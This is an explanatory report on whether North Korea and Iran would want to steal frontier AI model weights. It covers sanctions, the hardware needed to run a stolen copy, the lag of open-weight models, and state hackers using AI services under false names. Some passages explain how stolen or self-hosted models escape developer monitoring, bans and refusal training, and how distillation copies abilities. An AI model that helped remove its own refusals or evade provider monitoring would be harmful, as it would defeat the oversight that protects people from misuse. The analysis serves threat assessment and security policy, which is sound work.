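# Motives North Korea and Iran would have to steal frontier AI model weights

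## Model weights, the two states, and what a motive is

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns during training and then uses to answer questions. Anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the system without the company that built it. North Korea and Iran both have long records of breaking into foreign computer networks. Both are under heavy sanctions, and neither can lawfully buy the American chips on which leading AI companies train their strongest models. Either has clear reasons to want a copy of such a model. Whether either would go to the trouble of stealing one is less clear, because capable models are free to download and North Korea, at least, has more direct ways of making money from hacking.

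Neither government has publicly declared an interest in stealing weights, so their motives have to be inferred from what they have done in other fields. Sanctions notices, indictments and incident reports document much of that conduct. Most ideas about what either state would do with stolen weights are conjecture.

### What a thief gets

A language model like those behind today's chatbots contains billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After this is repeated over an enormous amount of text, the numbers encode what the model can do. Using the finished model is called inference. The numbers stay fixed, and the computer uses them to turn each request into an answer or, in systems that can operate software, an action.

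Training a model costs far more than any single use of it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of text (four tokens make about three words). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Those models and prices are now old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The gap between training and inference costs makes theft tempting, because a thief avoids the training bill and pays only for use.

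According to RAND, a thief also needs compute and the model's architecture. Compute means the specialised chips and the power to run them, and the thief needs only enough for inference. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into. RAND thought it was harder to protect than the weights, because more people need to know it and an engineer can memorise it. A thief might also work it out from the weights.

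Stealing the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached at the time, gives the thief a copy that the developer cannot control or recall. Developers limit misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what customers do and banning accounts. Monitoring and bans stop working once the model runs on someone else's machines, and further training can remove the refusals. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now push AI companies towards caution.

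However, the weights do not include the training data, the training code or the know-how of the people who trained the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that weights reveal the architecture and little else about how to build a model. The exception he allows is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, which might reveal research secrets when asked. He also points out that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too, but that would be a separate theft with its own value. The weights alone give the thief nothing of the next version, and their advantage fades as other developers catch up.

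### The actors

North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency is the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a military body formed in 2009 from several older spying and special-operations offices. Most of the hacking groups that Western governments track as North Korean belong to it. The US Treasury sanctioned the bureau in 2010, three groups it tied to the bureau (Lazarus, Bluenoroff and Andariel) in 2019, and Kimsuky, which mainly gathers intelligence, in 2023. Kimsuky answers directly to the bureau, according to a Treasury finding reported in the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *Хакеры из Северной Кореи автоматизировали свои атаки с помощью ИИ*. US and South Korean authorities cited in The Indian Express' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks* say that the country has for years used such units for espionage, financial theft and raising revenue. The bureau could therefore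 want a model as a tool for its spies or as a source of money, and an outsider watching the break-in might not be able to tell which.

Iran splits the work between two services that often compete. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, or Revolutionary Guards, is a military force separate from the regular army that answers to the Supreme Leader. It runs the country's missile forces and has its own intelligence organisation and cyber units. The Ministry of Intelligence is the civilian service. In 2022 US Cyber Command identified the hacking group MuddyWater as part of the ministry. Both services also use private contractors. In 2018 US prosecutors alleged that a Tehran company, the Mabna Institute, had broken into more than 300 universities, much of it on behalf of the Guards. In 2020 the US Treasury described another company, Rana Intelligence Computing, as a front for the ministry.

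Contractors make it hard to speak of "Iran's" motive because they may act for their own reasons. In 2022 the United States charged three Iranians over ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. The Treasury linked the men's employers to the Guards, but US officials said the men seemed to be working for their own profit. Such a contractor might steal a model without the government asking for it, and the government might then find a use for it.

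### The sanctions

United Nations (UN) sanctions on North Korea began in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and at first mostly targeted weapons, but they now also cover ordinary technology. A 2016 Security Council resolution suspended most scientific and technical cooperation with the country. Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, banned selling it industrial machinery and electrical equipment, in customs categories broad enough to include computers and chips. These bans remain in force, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had monitored them.

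Iran's case is more disputed. The UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany declared Iran in serious breach of that agreement and triggered "snapback", which restored the earlier UN resolutions at the end of September. Russia and China reject the move as invalid. The restored resolutions cover nuclear and missile technology, conventional arms, and the assets of listed people and companies, including parts of the Guards. They contain no general ban on computers, so AI chips for a civilian university might not raise a problem under them, though chips for a missile laboratory plainly would.

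US law is the main barrier to Iran obtaining chips and software, and a second barrier for North Korea. American exporters need a licence to send North Korea nearly anything except food and medicine. A trade embargo dating from 1995 bars the export of most American goods, technology and services to Iran, with exceptions such as some tools for personal communication. US export rules also cover many foreign-made products that rely on American technology. No American developer could lawfully sell either government a copy of its model weights.

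That gives both states a reason to consider theft that a country able to make ordinary purchases would lack. Weights are also a file, so they can cross a border without going through customs. The hardware needed to run them has to be shipped, and the sanctions are one cause of both countries' shortage of advanced chips.

### Wanting a model and paying to steal it

A motive is a reason to act. It is separate from capability, which is the staff, skill and money needed to act, and from opportunity, which is a way in, such as a careless employee or an unpatched server. Writing about hostile states often confuses the three. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts show that its hackers can get into well-guarded companies and that its government wants money, but not that it wants a language model. A state may also want something badly and have no means of getting it.

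A state can want a frontier model without having a motive to steal one, because it may be able to get most of what it wants elsewhere. Added value is what stolen weights would give a state beyond what it can get from models it can already download or use through ordinary accounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stolen model would do the work of 100 analysts for an intelligence unit and the best free model would do the work of 90. The added value of the stolen model is the work of 10 analysts, which the state should weigh against the money, effort and risk the theft would involve, and against whatever else its hackers could have stolen in the same months.

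The size of the difference depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight models on prominent tests. Banerjee concludes that if free models trail by only a couple of months, frontier weights are worth little extra. This seems right for most work, but a small average lag can hide large gaps on particular tasks. If the free model fails outright at one job, such as finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended network, and the stolen model succeeds, then all of the stolen model's value for that job is extra. A motive for theft is therefore likely to rest on particular tasks rather than on a general wish for better AI.

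The North Korean hacking group Kimsuky appears to have found a way to use AI privately without stealing any weights. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians said it had found evidence that the group had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs for running AI models on one's own machines, along with a technique that lets a model search a chosen set of documents before it answers. According to The Indian Express, this would let the operators process documents without sending sensitive material to an outside AI service. 24tv.ua adds that a model's developer cannot block a copy running on the hackers' own servers.

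Two of the main benefits of stealing weights would be privacy and access that no provider can cut off. Kimsuky seems to have had both from software that anyone can download, though nobody has independently verified Genians' findings. The findings also don't show whether the group considers its free models good enough. If it doesn't, it would still have some motive to steal weights, but only for the work those models do badly.

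### The public record on weight theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. The two statements are compatible because weights can leak through people the developer trusted, without a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access.

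The record has changed since then, though less than some headlines suggest. In September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described several cases from the second quarter in which criminals stole companies' own AI models, source code and research, and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) lists North American and European victims in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and media. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026) gives more detail on one case, in which intruders at a healthcare organisation took company data, drug research, AI research data and the organisation's own models, then demanded a ransom.

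So it is no longer safe to say that nobody has stolen a proprietary model. But these accounts come from a single company and do not name the victims, and a healthcare organisation's in-house model is unlikely to be near the frontier. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals had later reached the development machines of Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and had taken datasets and "other AI-related data". The article does not mention weights or a state.

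Google wrote in February 2026 that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, the industry's term for skilled and patient hackers who usually work for a state. It did see frequent distillation, in which someone questions a model on a huge scale and trains another model on the answers, copying the first model's abilities without taking its weights. The September findings included a state espionage campaign against AI research at North American universities, medical centres and military institutes, but Google attributed it to China. The main public accusations of distillation also concern China. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that three US agencies had accused Chinese companies of it, and that the American developer Anthropic had counted over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through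 about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China's government rejects the accusations.

No public report up to early November 2026 appears to tie North Korea or Iran to an attempt to steal a frontier model's weights. This lack of reports is stronger evidence against theft for ransom or public release than against theft for a state's own secret use. A ransom demand would at least have alerted the developer, and a public release would have alerted everyone. A theft for secret use could have gone unreported, because copying leaves the original in place, victims do not always disclose a breach, and naming the state responsible can take months or years. However, RAND noted that frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect.

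## Whether North Korea or Iran could run stolen weights

North Korea and Iran both seem able to run a few copies of a stolen frontier model, but not thousands. The largest AI companies serve their models from data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts, and nothing public suggests that either state has anything similar. A common objection to the idea that either state would steal a model is that it could not run one at all. If that were true, it would rule out every motive that involves using the model.

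RAND called unrestricted use of stolen weights "eminently feasible" for a thief who also has the model's architecture and the compute to run the model (inference). Inference takes far fewer chips than training. Training GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of GPU-years, the equivalent of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, working for a year.

The low price RAND gives for inference assumes a buyer who can legally buy or rent chips. A state under embargo has to work out what kind of chips it needs and how many it needs in one place.

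The architecture is probably the easier of the two requirements. Weights are stored as arrays of numbers, and the shapes of the arrays show how many layers the model has and how wide they are, but not details such as how the model represents word order. The thief also needs the tokeniser, a small file that turns text into the numbers the model reads. An engineer could try likely options for the missing architectural details until the output made sense, but it would be simpler to copy the developer's inference code in the same break-in. If the developer used something other than Nvidia chips, the engineer might have to rewrite that code, which takes skill, but both states have programmers who could plausibly do it.

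### How much hardware one copy needs

Developers keep the size of their frontier models secret, so this example is only illustrative. A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's A100 and H100, two chips that AI companies have used widely, hold up to 80 GB each, so the weights alone require 13 chips (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). Vendors usually sell these chips in servers of eight, so in practice the thief needs two servers.

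Engineers can also round each parameter to 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The weights then take up 500 GB of the 640 GB in one eight-chip server, leaving 140 GB for working memory.

Working memory limits how many people or programs can use the model at once. For each session, the chips store intermediate results for every token so far to avoid computing them again. If the model has 60 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, it needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token. A session of 100,000 tokens, such as a program working through a large body of code, takes about 25 GB, so the server has room for five. It could instead hold about 55 sessions of 10,000 tokens, each enough for a long document and some questions about it.

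The chips have to read through the weights once to produce the next token for all these sessions. Eight H100s can together read about 27,000 GB a second, enough to read 500 GB of weights about 50 times a second at best. If real performance is half that, five long sessions would produce a total of about 125 tokens a second. Over a day that is more than 10 million tokens, or about eight million words, which is more than a small team of analysts could read.

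An eight-chip H100 server has sold for around $300,000, though a buyer on the black market would pay more. It draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as four electric kettles, and cooling takes additional power. A frontier model may be much larger than the one in the example. A model with five trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would need at least 32 chips, or four servers costing about $1.2 million. North Korea takes far more than that in cryptocurrency thefts.

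A patient user might not need AI chips at all. Ordinary server memory can hold the weights, and hobbyists have run open-weight models with several hundred billion parameters on machines without graphics chips, at a few words a second. Daily NK's *North Korea releases details about development real time license plate recognition technology* described North Korean researchers as apparently using ordinary processors for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, because they lacked good graphics cards. A model this slow could still answer a hard technical question overnight, but it would be nearly useless for breaking into a network, where a program may have to take hundreds of steps before the defenders notice.

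### Which aims need thousands of copies

Anthropic said in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents, which are running copies of a model that carry out tasks by operating software, were active at once on its main internal platform. At five long sessions per server, the example model would need 6,000 servers to run that many. Those servers would hold 48,000 chips, cost about $1.8 billion and draw 60 megawatts before cooling. With short sessions, about 550 servers would be enough, and they would cost around $165 million. Anthropic's models and hardware surely differ from the example, so these figures show only the scale.

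A thief can demand a ransom for the weights, sell them or publish them without running the model, though a buyer might want a demonstration first. Running the model on a few servers would be enough to help a group of weapons engineers, sort stolen documents or study one target's software.

Other aims would take far more than a few servers, including watching a whole population's messages, attacking thousands of companies at once, and automating AI research as Anthropic is trying to do. In *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, Patrick quotes South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a state think tank, which warns that high-performance computing could greatly increase the number of attacks and thefts a small staff can attempt in a given time.

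One copy of a stolen model might find an unknown software flaw, but a hundred copies trying different approaches would probably find it sooner. Speed matters because the software's owner may find and fix the flaw first. A state with two servers would get some of the benefit of using a stolen model to search for flaws, but would lose much of the rest to rivals with more chips.

### What North Korea has

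The best public evidence comes from AI papers that researchers at Kim Il Sung University and other North Korean institutions published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. The same South Korean institute studied these papers. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) reports that the North Korean researchers had used two Nvidia products, the Tesla P100 and the GeForce RTX 2070, and a Qualcomm phone chip, all dating from 2016 to 2018. The institute concluded that North Korea has at least consumer graphics cards and servers on the scale of a research institute, but has not necessarily built any large AI infrastructure.

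Daily NK's older article, written when Nvidia's current cards were the 3000 series, reported that the laboratories of Kim Il Sung University had GTX 980 cards, which came out in 2014. The table shows how many of each card it would take just to hold the example model at 4 bits.

| Graphics card | Year of release | Memory | Cards needed for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 980 | 2014 | 4 GB | 125 |
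| Tesla P100 | 2016 | 16 GB | 32 |
| RTX 2070 | 2018 | 8 GB | 63 |
| A100 (largest version) | 2020 | 80 GB | 7 |

Running a frontier model on dozens of P100s might be possible but would be difficult. The cards would have to pass data to one another constantly over slow connections, and the operators would need extra cards for working memory. If the published papers covered all of North Korea's hardware, the objection that it couldn't run stolen weights would be fairly strong.

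North Korea almost certainly has better computing hardware than its university researchers have named in published papers. Those papers include only what the researchers were willing to disclose, and they cover work such as face recognition and speech synthesis that doesn't need anything better. Hackers and missile designers don't publish lists of their equipment. The Kimsuky group already runs models on its own servers, according to 24tv.ua, but no public account describes the machines.

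Some of the cards may be outside North Korea. *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, published by 38 North, a research group that monitors the country, counted roughly 70 publications between 2017 and 2023 that North Koreans wrote with Chinese institutions, though not all of them concerned AI. These collaborations continued despite the UN's 2016 ban on most scientific cooperation with North Korea. A North Korean working with a Chinese university might well use that university's computers, although 38 North does not claim that any did.

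Judging by the age of the cards, North Korean scientists seem to use hardware some five to ten years after its release, perhaps because it is then cheap and plentiful second-hand. If that pattern holds, they would be getting A100s about now. This is conjecture, and the A100 is more expensive and more closely watched than a gaming card. But seven or eight A100s would make running stolen weights more feasible than any number of RTX 2070s would.

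North Korea could find the electricity to run stolen weights, despite its shortages. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025) lists three structural limits on North Korean AI: a shortage of data caused by the country's closed network, energy problems and poor hardware. Stolen weights would get round the data shortage because the model is already trained. Energy problems would hardly affect a single server, which a diesel generator could power. South Korean estimates put the North's electricity output at around 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 3 gigawatts, so the 60 megawatts in the larger example would be about 2% of the national supply. The government could divert that much, but factories and homes that already suffer power cuts would have to do without it.

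Rivalry between state agencies could also make it harder for North Korea to run stolen weights. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) says that competition and poor cooperation between agencies held back the country's digitalisation before it placed the work under a ministry in 2021. If several institutes each own a few good chips, bringing them together in one place may take an order from the country's leadership.

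The objection is much stronger for use at scale. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* quotes 38 North's view that the lack of any large data centres could hamper the deployment of the most advanced models. 38 North was writing about a state chatbot for science questions, which may have many users. It also noted that some open-weight models run on modest PCs, with simpler and less complete results. Regime Watch's *National Exhibition of IT Successes Continues in DPRK* reposted a North Korean media advertisement in 2025 for a home-built "cloud calculation system" at Kim Il Sung University, but the advertisement shows little about how much computing power the system has.

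### What Iran has

Iran's chip stocks are harder to judge because there is less public evidence about them. In 2021 Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran unveiled Simorgh, a supercomputer that Iran presented as a national achievement. Its stated speed was 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion calculations a second. Eight H100 chips have about the same peak speed in the high-precision arithmetic normally used to rank supercomputers. Language models use less precise arithmetic, at which the H100s would be far faster than Simorgh. So one smuggled server with eight H100s might be better suited to running stolen weights.

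Iran also has a larger consumer market than North Korea and trades more with its neighbours. Iranian shops have openly sold recent Nvidia gaming cards despite the US embargo. The best gaming card of 2022 has 24 GB of memory, so 21 of them could hold the example model at 4 bits. They would run it slowly, but any well-funded contractor could probably assemble them without state help.

Electricity shortages would make it difficult for Iran to run anything large. In the summer of 2025, the Iranian authorities closed government offices in many provinces to save power. However, Iran has hosted a big bitcoin-mining industry, which the analysis firm Elliptic estimated in 2021 at 4.5% of the world total. Bitcoin machines can't run language models, but the industry shows that people in Iran can import specialised computing hardware in bulk and find the power for it even during household blackouts.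 The government has sometimes ordered the mines to stop during shortages, but it might be less willing to switch off its own project.

Israel and the United States have also bombed Iran, including in the twelve-day war of June 2025. Public damage assessments have concentrated on nuclear and missile sites, so outsiders can't tell how many servers the strikes destroyed or whether war has left Iran unable to run a large model. War does give Iran a reason to avoid building a large data centre, which satellites can see and bombs can hit, but a single server can fit in a basement.

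### Export controls and how buyers get round them

US rules on selling AI chips to China depend largely on performance, with the tightest limits on the most powerful chips, but the embargoes on North Korea and Iran cover even ordinary graphics cards. Neither country can make a substitute. The Moscow Times, relaying a 2025 report by the news site NK News, said South Korean authorities knew of only three semiconductor plants operating in North Korea.

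The director of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute told a pro-Pyongyang outlet in Japan that AI is a core target of UN sanctions and that cooperation with other countries therefore "faces significant obstacles". He was talking about exchanges of students and researchers, but the remark is a rare admission from inside North Korea that sanctions hold its AI work back.

In February 2024 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, reported more than 290 foreign electronic components in one North Korean missile recovered in Ukraine, most of them linked to American companies. *North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine* (Sokolin, October 2026) reported that the organisation had since found heavy use of counterfeit American and European parts, which suggests that sanctions are making the originals hard to get. A missile can fly with counterfeits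 of simple parts, but nobody is known to make a working counterfeit of an H100.

But a missile programme needs a steady supply of parts, whereas the example model needs one delivery of eight chips. Export controls are much better at preventing repeated purchases than a single one. They are strongest at the first sale, when the manufacturer knows its customer. After that, a dealer can resell the server to a company in another country, which can resell it again, and each seller may lie about its destination.

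Smugglers have moved AI chips to China in this way on a large scale. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be over 5,000 chips, enough for more than 600 copies of the example model. The case shows that a determined buyer with cash can find a seller, but it concerned China, and nothing in it shows that chips went on to North Korea or Iran.

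The South Korean institute suspects that North Korea's older cards came through second-hand markets or third countries. In an earlier report, which 羅 also describes, it suggested a supply route centred on China that also used shipping and financial channels in South-East Asia. The institute inferred this from the presence of the cards. A Human Rights Foundation (HRF) newsletter describes some of the chips as smuggled, which is a firmer claim than the one 羅 attributes to the institute.

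China could also supply its own chips. A server with eight of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, at 64 GB each, would have 512 GB of memory, enough to hold the example model but with almost nothing left over for working memory. However, Chinese AI companies want more of these chips than Huawei can make, and Beijing would probably have to approve or tolerate a sale. Russia is a less promising supplier because it relies heavily on imports for its own high-performance chips, according to a former South Korean diplomat cited by The Moscow Times.

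### Running the model abroad

A state could also rent an AI server by the hour from a cloud company and use it over the internet. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $20 an hour, or about $175,000 for a year of continuous use. The state would not have to move any hardware across a border, and it could stop paying when the job was done.

US sanctions cover such services too, so the customer would have to hide its identity, which North Korea has plenty of practice doing. Kim, in *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, cites Anthropic's August 2025 disclosure that IT workers linked to the country had used commercial AI services to disguise their identities and complete technical work for foreign employers. A false identity good enough to get someone a job might also get them a cloud account. hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence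 and cloud services* reports that the researcher Hyuk Kim has called on cloud companies to vet their customers more strictly, so that North Korea cannot use their machines to develop military technology. His warning concerns potential access, and the article does not show that North Korea has rented chips to run a large model.

Hosting stolen weights abroad gives up much of what makes them attractive. The owner of the machines can see who pays, when the chips are busy and where the traffic goes. The owner can also cut the customer off, and a court can order it to preserve or hand over the disks' contents. If the developer has noticed the theft, investigators could search a suspect's rented storage for the stolen file. Encryption protects the file in storage, but the chips in ordinary servers have to hold it unencrypted while they use it.

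Either country could limit the exposure by renting computing hardware for a few weeks and distilling the stolen copy into a smaller model that could run domestically. The smaller model would probably lose some of the ability on hard tasks that made the original worth stealing.

Servers in a friendly country would be safer from American investigators. North Korean hackers have long worked from China, and a server in a rented office there would not have to be smuggled into North Korea. The Chinese authorities could still find the server and might copy the weights for themselves.

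## What stolen weights would add to free models and ordinary accounts

A state that can run a stolen model can also download and run a free one. This is the main reason to doubt that North Korea or Iran would steal weights for any purpose, including resale, since a buyer would pay less for a model close to a free one.

The best free models trail the frontier by only a few months. When they aren't good enough, an operator can use a false name to open an account with a commercial service and use the frontier model. If both points hold, stealing the weights would add very little, but the size of the gap and the usefulness of an account are debatable.

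### How far free models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. It combines many tests into one score for each model. For each day, it finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than the best open one. This rule is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the statistical re-runs. Requiring a higher score outright would have made the lag six months.

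Other general estimates of the lag range from about three to eight months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

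The choice of tests probably explains some of the spread. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests could overstate the gap, since testers may run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance.

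*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) first comparison on hacking, was published in July 2026. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short security tasks and on longer attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it on the short tasks, and one released nearly seven months before it on the networks. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, gave a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The methods differ, so this doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

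AISI warned readers not to extend its results to other abilities. Nobody seems to have published a similar figure for missile design or for sorting intercepted messages, so a state interested in those would have to guess from general scores.

The gap also varies widely from task to task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected organisations.

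| Test | GLM-5.2 (free) | Mythos Preview (restricted) |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Hard security puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The two models score almost the same in mathematics and science, though both are so close to the maximum that these tests could hardly show a larger difference. On the programming and browser tests, the restricted model scores about two to three times as high. CAISI keeps the program-rewriting test private, so developers can't tune a model for it. Z.ai places the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

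An intelligence service that wants to summarise stolen documents would probably gain little by replacing GLM-5.2 with a stolen model, but a unit that builds attacks on well-defended software might gain a lot.

### When a stolen lead runs out

The lag also limits how long stolen weights stay ahead of free models. Suppose free models take six months to match a frontier model. Thieves who copy its weights two months after release and need another month to get them running would have a three-month advantage. With Epoch AI's figure of four months for the lag, the advantage would be one month, and with CAISI's figure of eight, it would be five.

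Thieves who copied the same model three months before its release would have eight months to use it before free models caught up (the six-month lag plus three months, less one for setting up). The date of the theft can therefore matter more than which estimate of the lag is right.

A customer with an account doesn't have this problem, because the developer offers each new model as it comes out, while a thief has to break in again. Banerjee suspects that a thief would get many chances, but he notes that there might be only one, because developers would probably tighten security after a theft.

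A stolen model's results can stay useful after free models catch up. If the model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program, the state can exploit it until someone fixes it, and if the model solves an engineering problem, the state can keep using the solution. Even a short lead over free models could therefore be worth having for a state that already knows which targets or problems it would use the model on.

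But software makers may be searching for flaws with the same model. A post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a paper on 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview early. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, but only about 40% more than 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the model. Still, a thief who starts searching months after the model's owner will probably find fewer flaws left to use.

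### Accounts under false names

The leading American developers do not offer their models in North Korea or Iran, but hackers from both countries have used them. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to a state-linked group from each country. The North Korean group, which overlaps with Kimsuky, had looked up defence experts, drafted text for phishing (messages that trick people into opening a file or giving up a password) and asked about published software flaws. The Iranian group, which Microsoft connected to the Revolutionary Guards, had asked for help with code, phishing messages and avoiding detection.

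OpenAI banned more Iranian accounts later in 2024. Some belonged to CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Revolutionary Guards that has attacked industrial control equipment. OpenAI banned more North Korean accounts in early 2025. Google said in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked. In August 2025 Anthropic said its systems had banned accounts tied to a North Korean malware campaign before the owners could enter any requests.

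So hackers can use accounts under false names, at least for a while. The companies can report only the accounts they catch, and nobody outside knows how many they miss. A ban also does limited damage to a hacker who can open another account. Most of the activity in these reports was routine, and today's free models could do nearly all of it. OpenAI said at the time that its models gave the hackers only small advantages over tools they already had, but those models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

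The provider can also learn what the hackers are doing. In November 2025 Google reported that MuddyWater, the hacking group tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence, had asked Gemini for help with a script. The request contained an encryption key and the address of a server the group used to control infected machines, and Google used this information to disrupt the campaign. For an intelligence service, exposing an operation this way is much worse than being banned. That is a good reason to run a model on its own machines, though the model could be a free one.

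### What Kimsuky runs on its own machines

Kimsuky may have reached the same conclusion. In August 2026 Genians published the evidence behind its finding that the North Korean group had set up AI models privately. The company had spent months studying servers that the group used to control infected computers. Whoever ran the servers had also used them to test software and do AI research.

The logs contained key files that Ollama, one of the three model-running programs on the machine, creates when it first starts, so the operator had at least launched it. They also contained a database that GPT4All creates when a user connects it to a collection of documents. Genians thinks Kimsuky could use this setup to search stolen files, which would help because spies often steal more than they can read. The operator had also collected speech-recognition software and components for building AI agents,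 including some that use graphics chips to speed up a model.

Genians found no sign that the group had trained a model. It judged that the operator was still learning to build existing models into attack tools, partly because the machine contained saved Korean-language tutorials on the basics. An operator at this stage needs practice more than a better model, and stolen frontier weights would not help much with that. However, one operator may not be typical of Kimsuky, let alone the whole Reconnaissance General Bureau. The three programs can also run models of very different quality, so finding them does not show how good the group's models were.

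The same operator still used commercial services. The logs show someone writing a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translating it with Google Translate and pasting the English into ChatGPT. The operator also used Cursor, an AI coding tool. Somatirtha's *North Korean Hackers Use ChatGPT to Forge South Korean Military IDs* summarizes an earlier Genians report in which suspected North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to make fake identity cards for a phishing campaign.

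Another request in the logs was to search some data carefully for cryptocurrency wallet details and passwords. Genians could not tell whether the operator ever sent this request to an AI service. The logs don't establish that the group kept sensitive work on its own machines and used ChatGPT for the rest.

Genians attributed the activity to Kimsuky partly because of North Korean spellings in the operator's typing and similarities to the group's earlier attacks. The Indian Express noted that Genians' findings remain unverified.

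### What only a stolen model would offer

Stolen weights would add something only for tasks that are too hard for free models and that a commercial provider would refuse, notice or reserve for trusted customers. The usual argument for stealing weights rather than using an account is that no developer can monitor, ban or restrict the user of stolen weights, but this is also true of free models, whose weights anyone can download.

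Advanced hacking best fits that description. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities. Mediafax reports that OpenAI offers another model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to selected customers. An ordinary account under a false name would not give North Korea or Iran any of these abilities.

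Government testers have measured the gap between free models and the leading American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the American models with Kimi K3, then about to become the strongest open-weight model for hacking. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results are closer to what a thief would get than to what a customer gets. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven out of ten.

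A patient attacker could partly make up for this by trying more often. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, nine attempts give a 61% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁹), about the same as one attempt with a model that succeeds 60% of the time. Free models are also cheap to run. But the simulated network had no defenders, so failed attempts had no consequences. In a real network, the first failure may alert the owner, who may stop the attacker before the ninth try.

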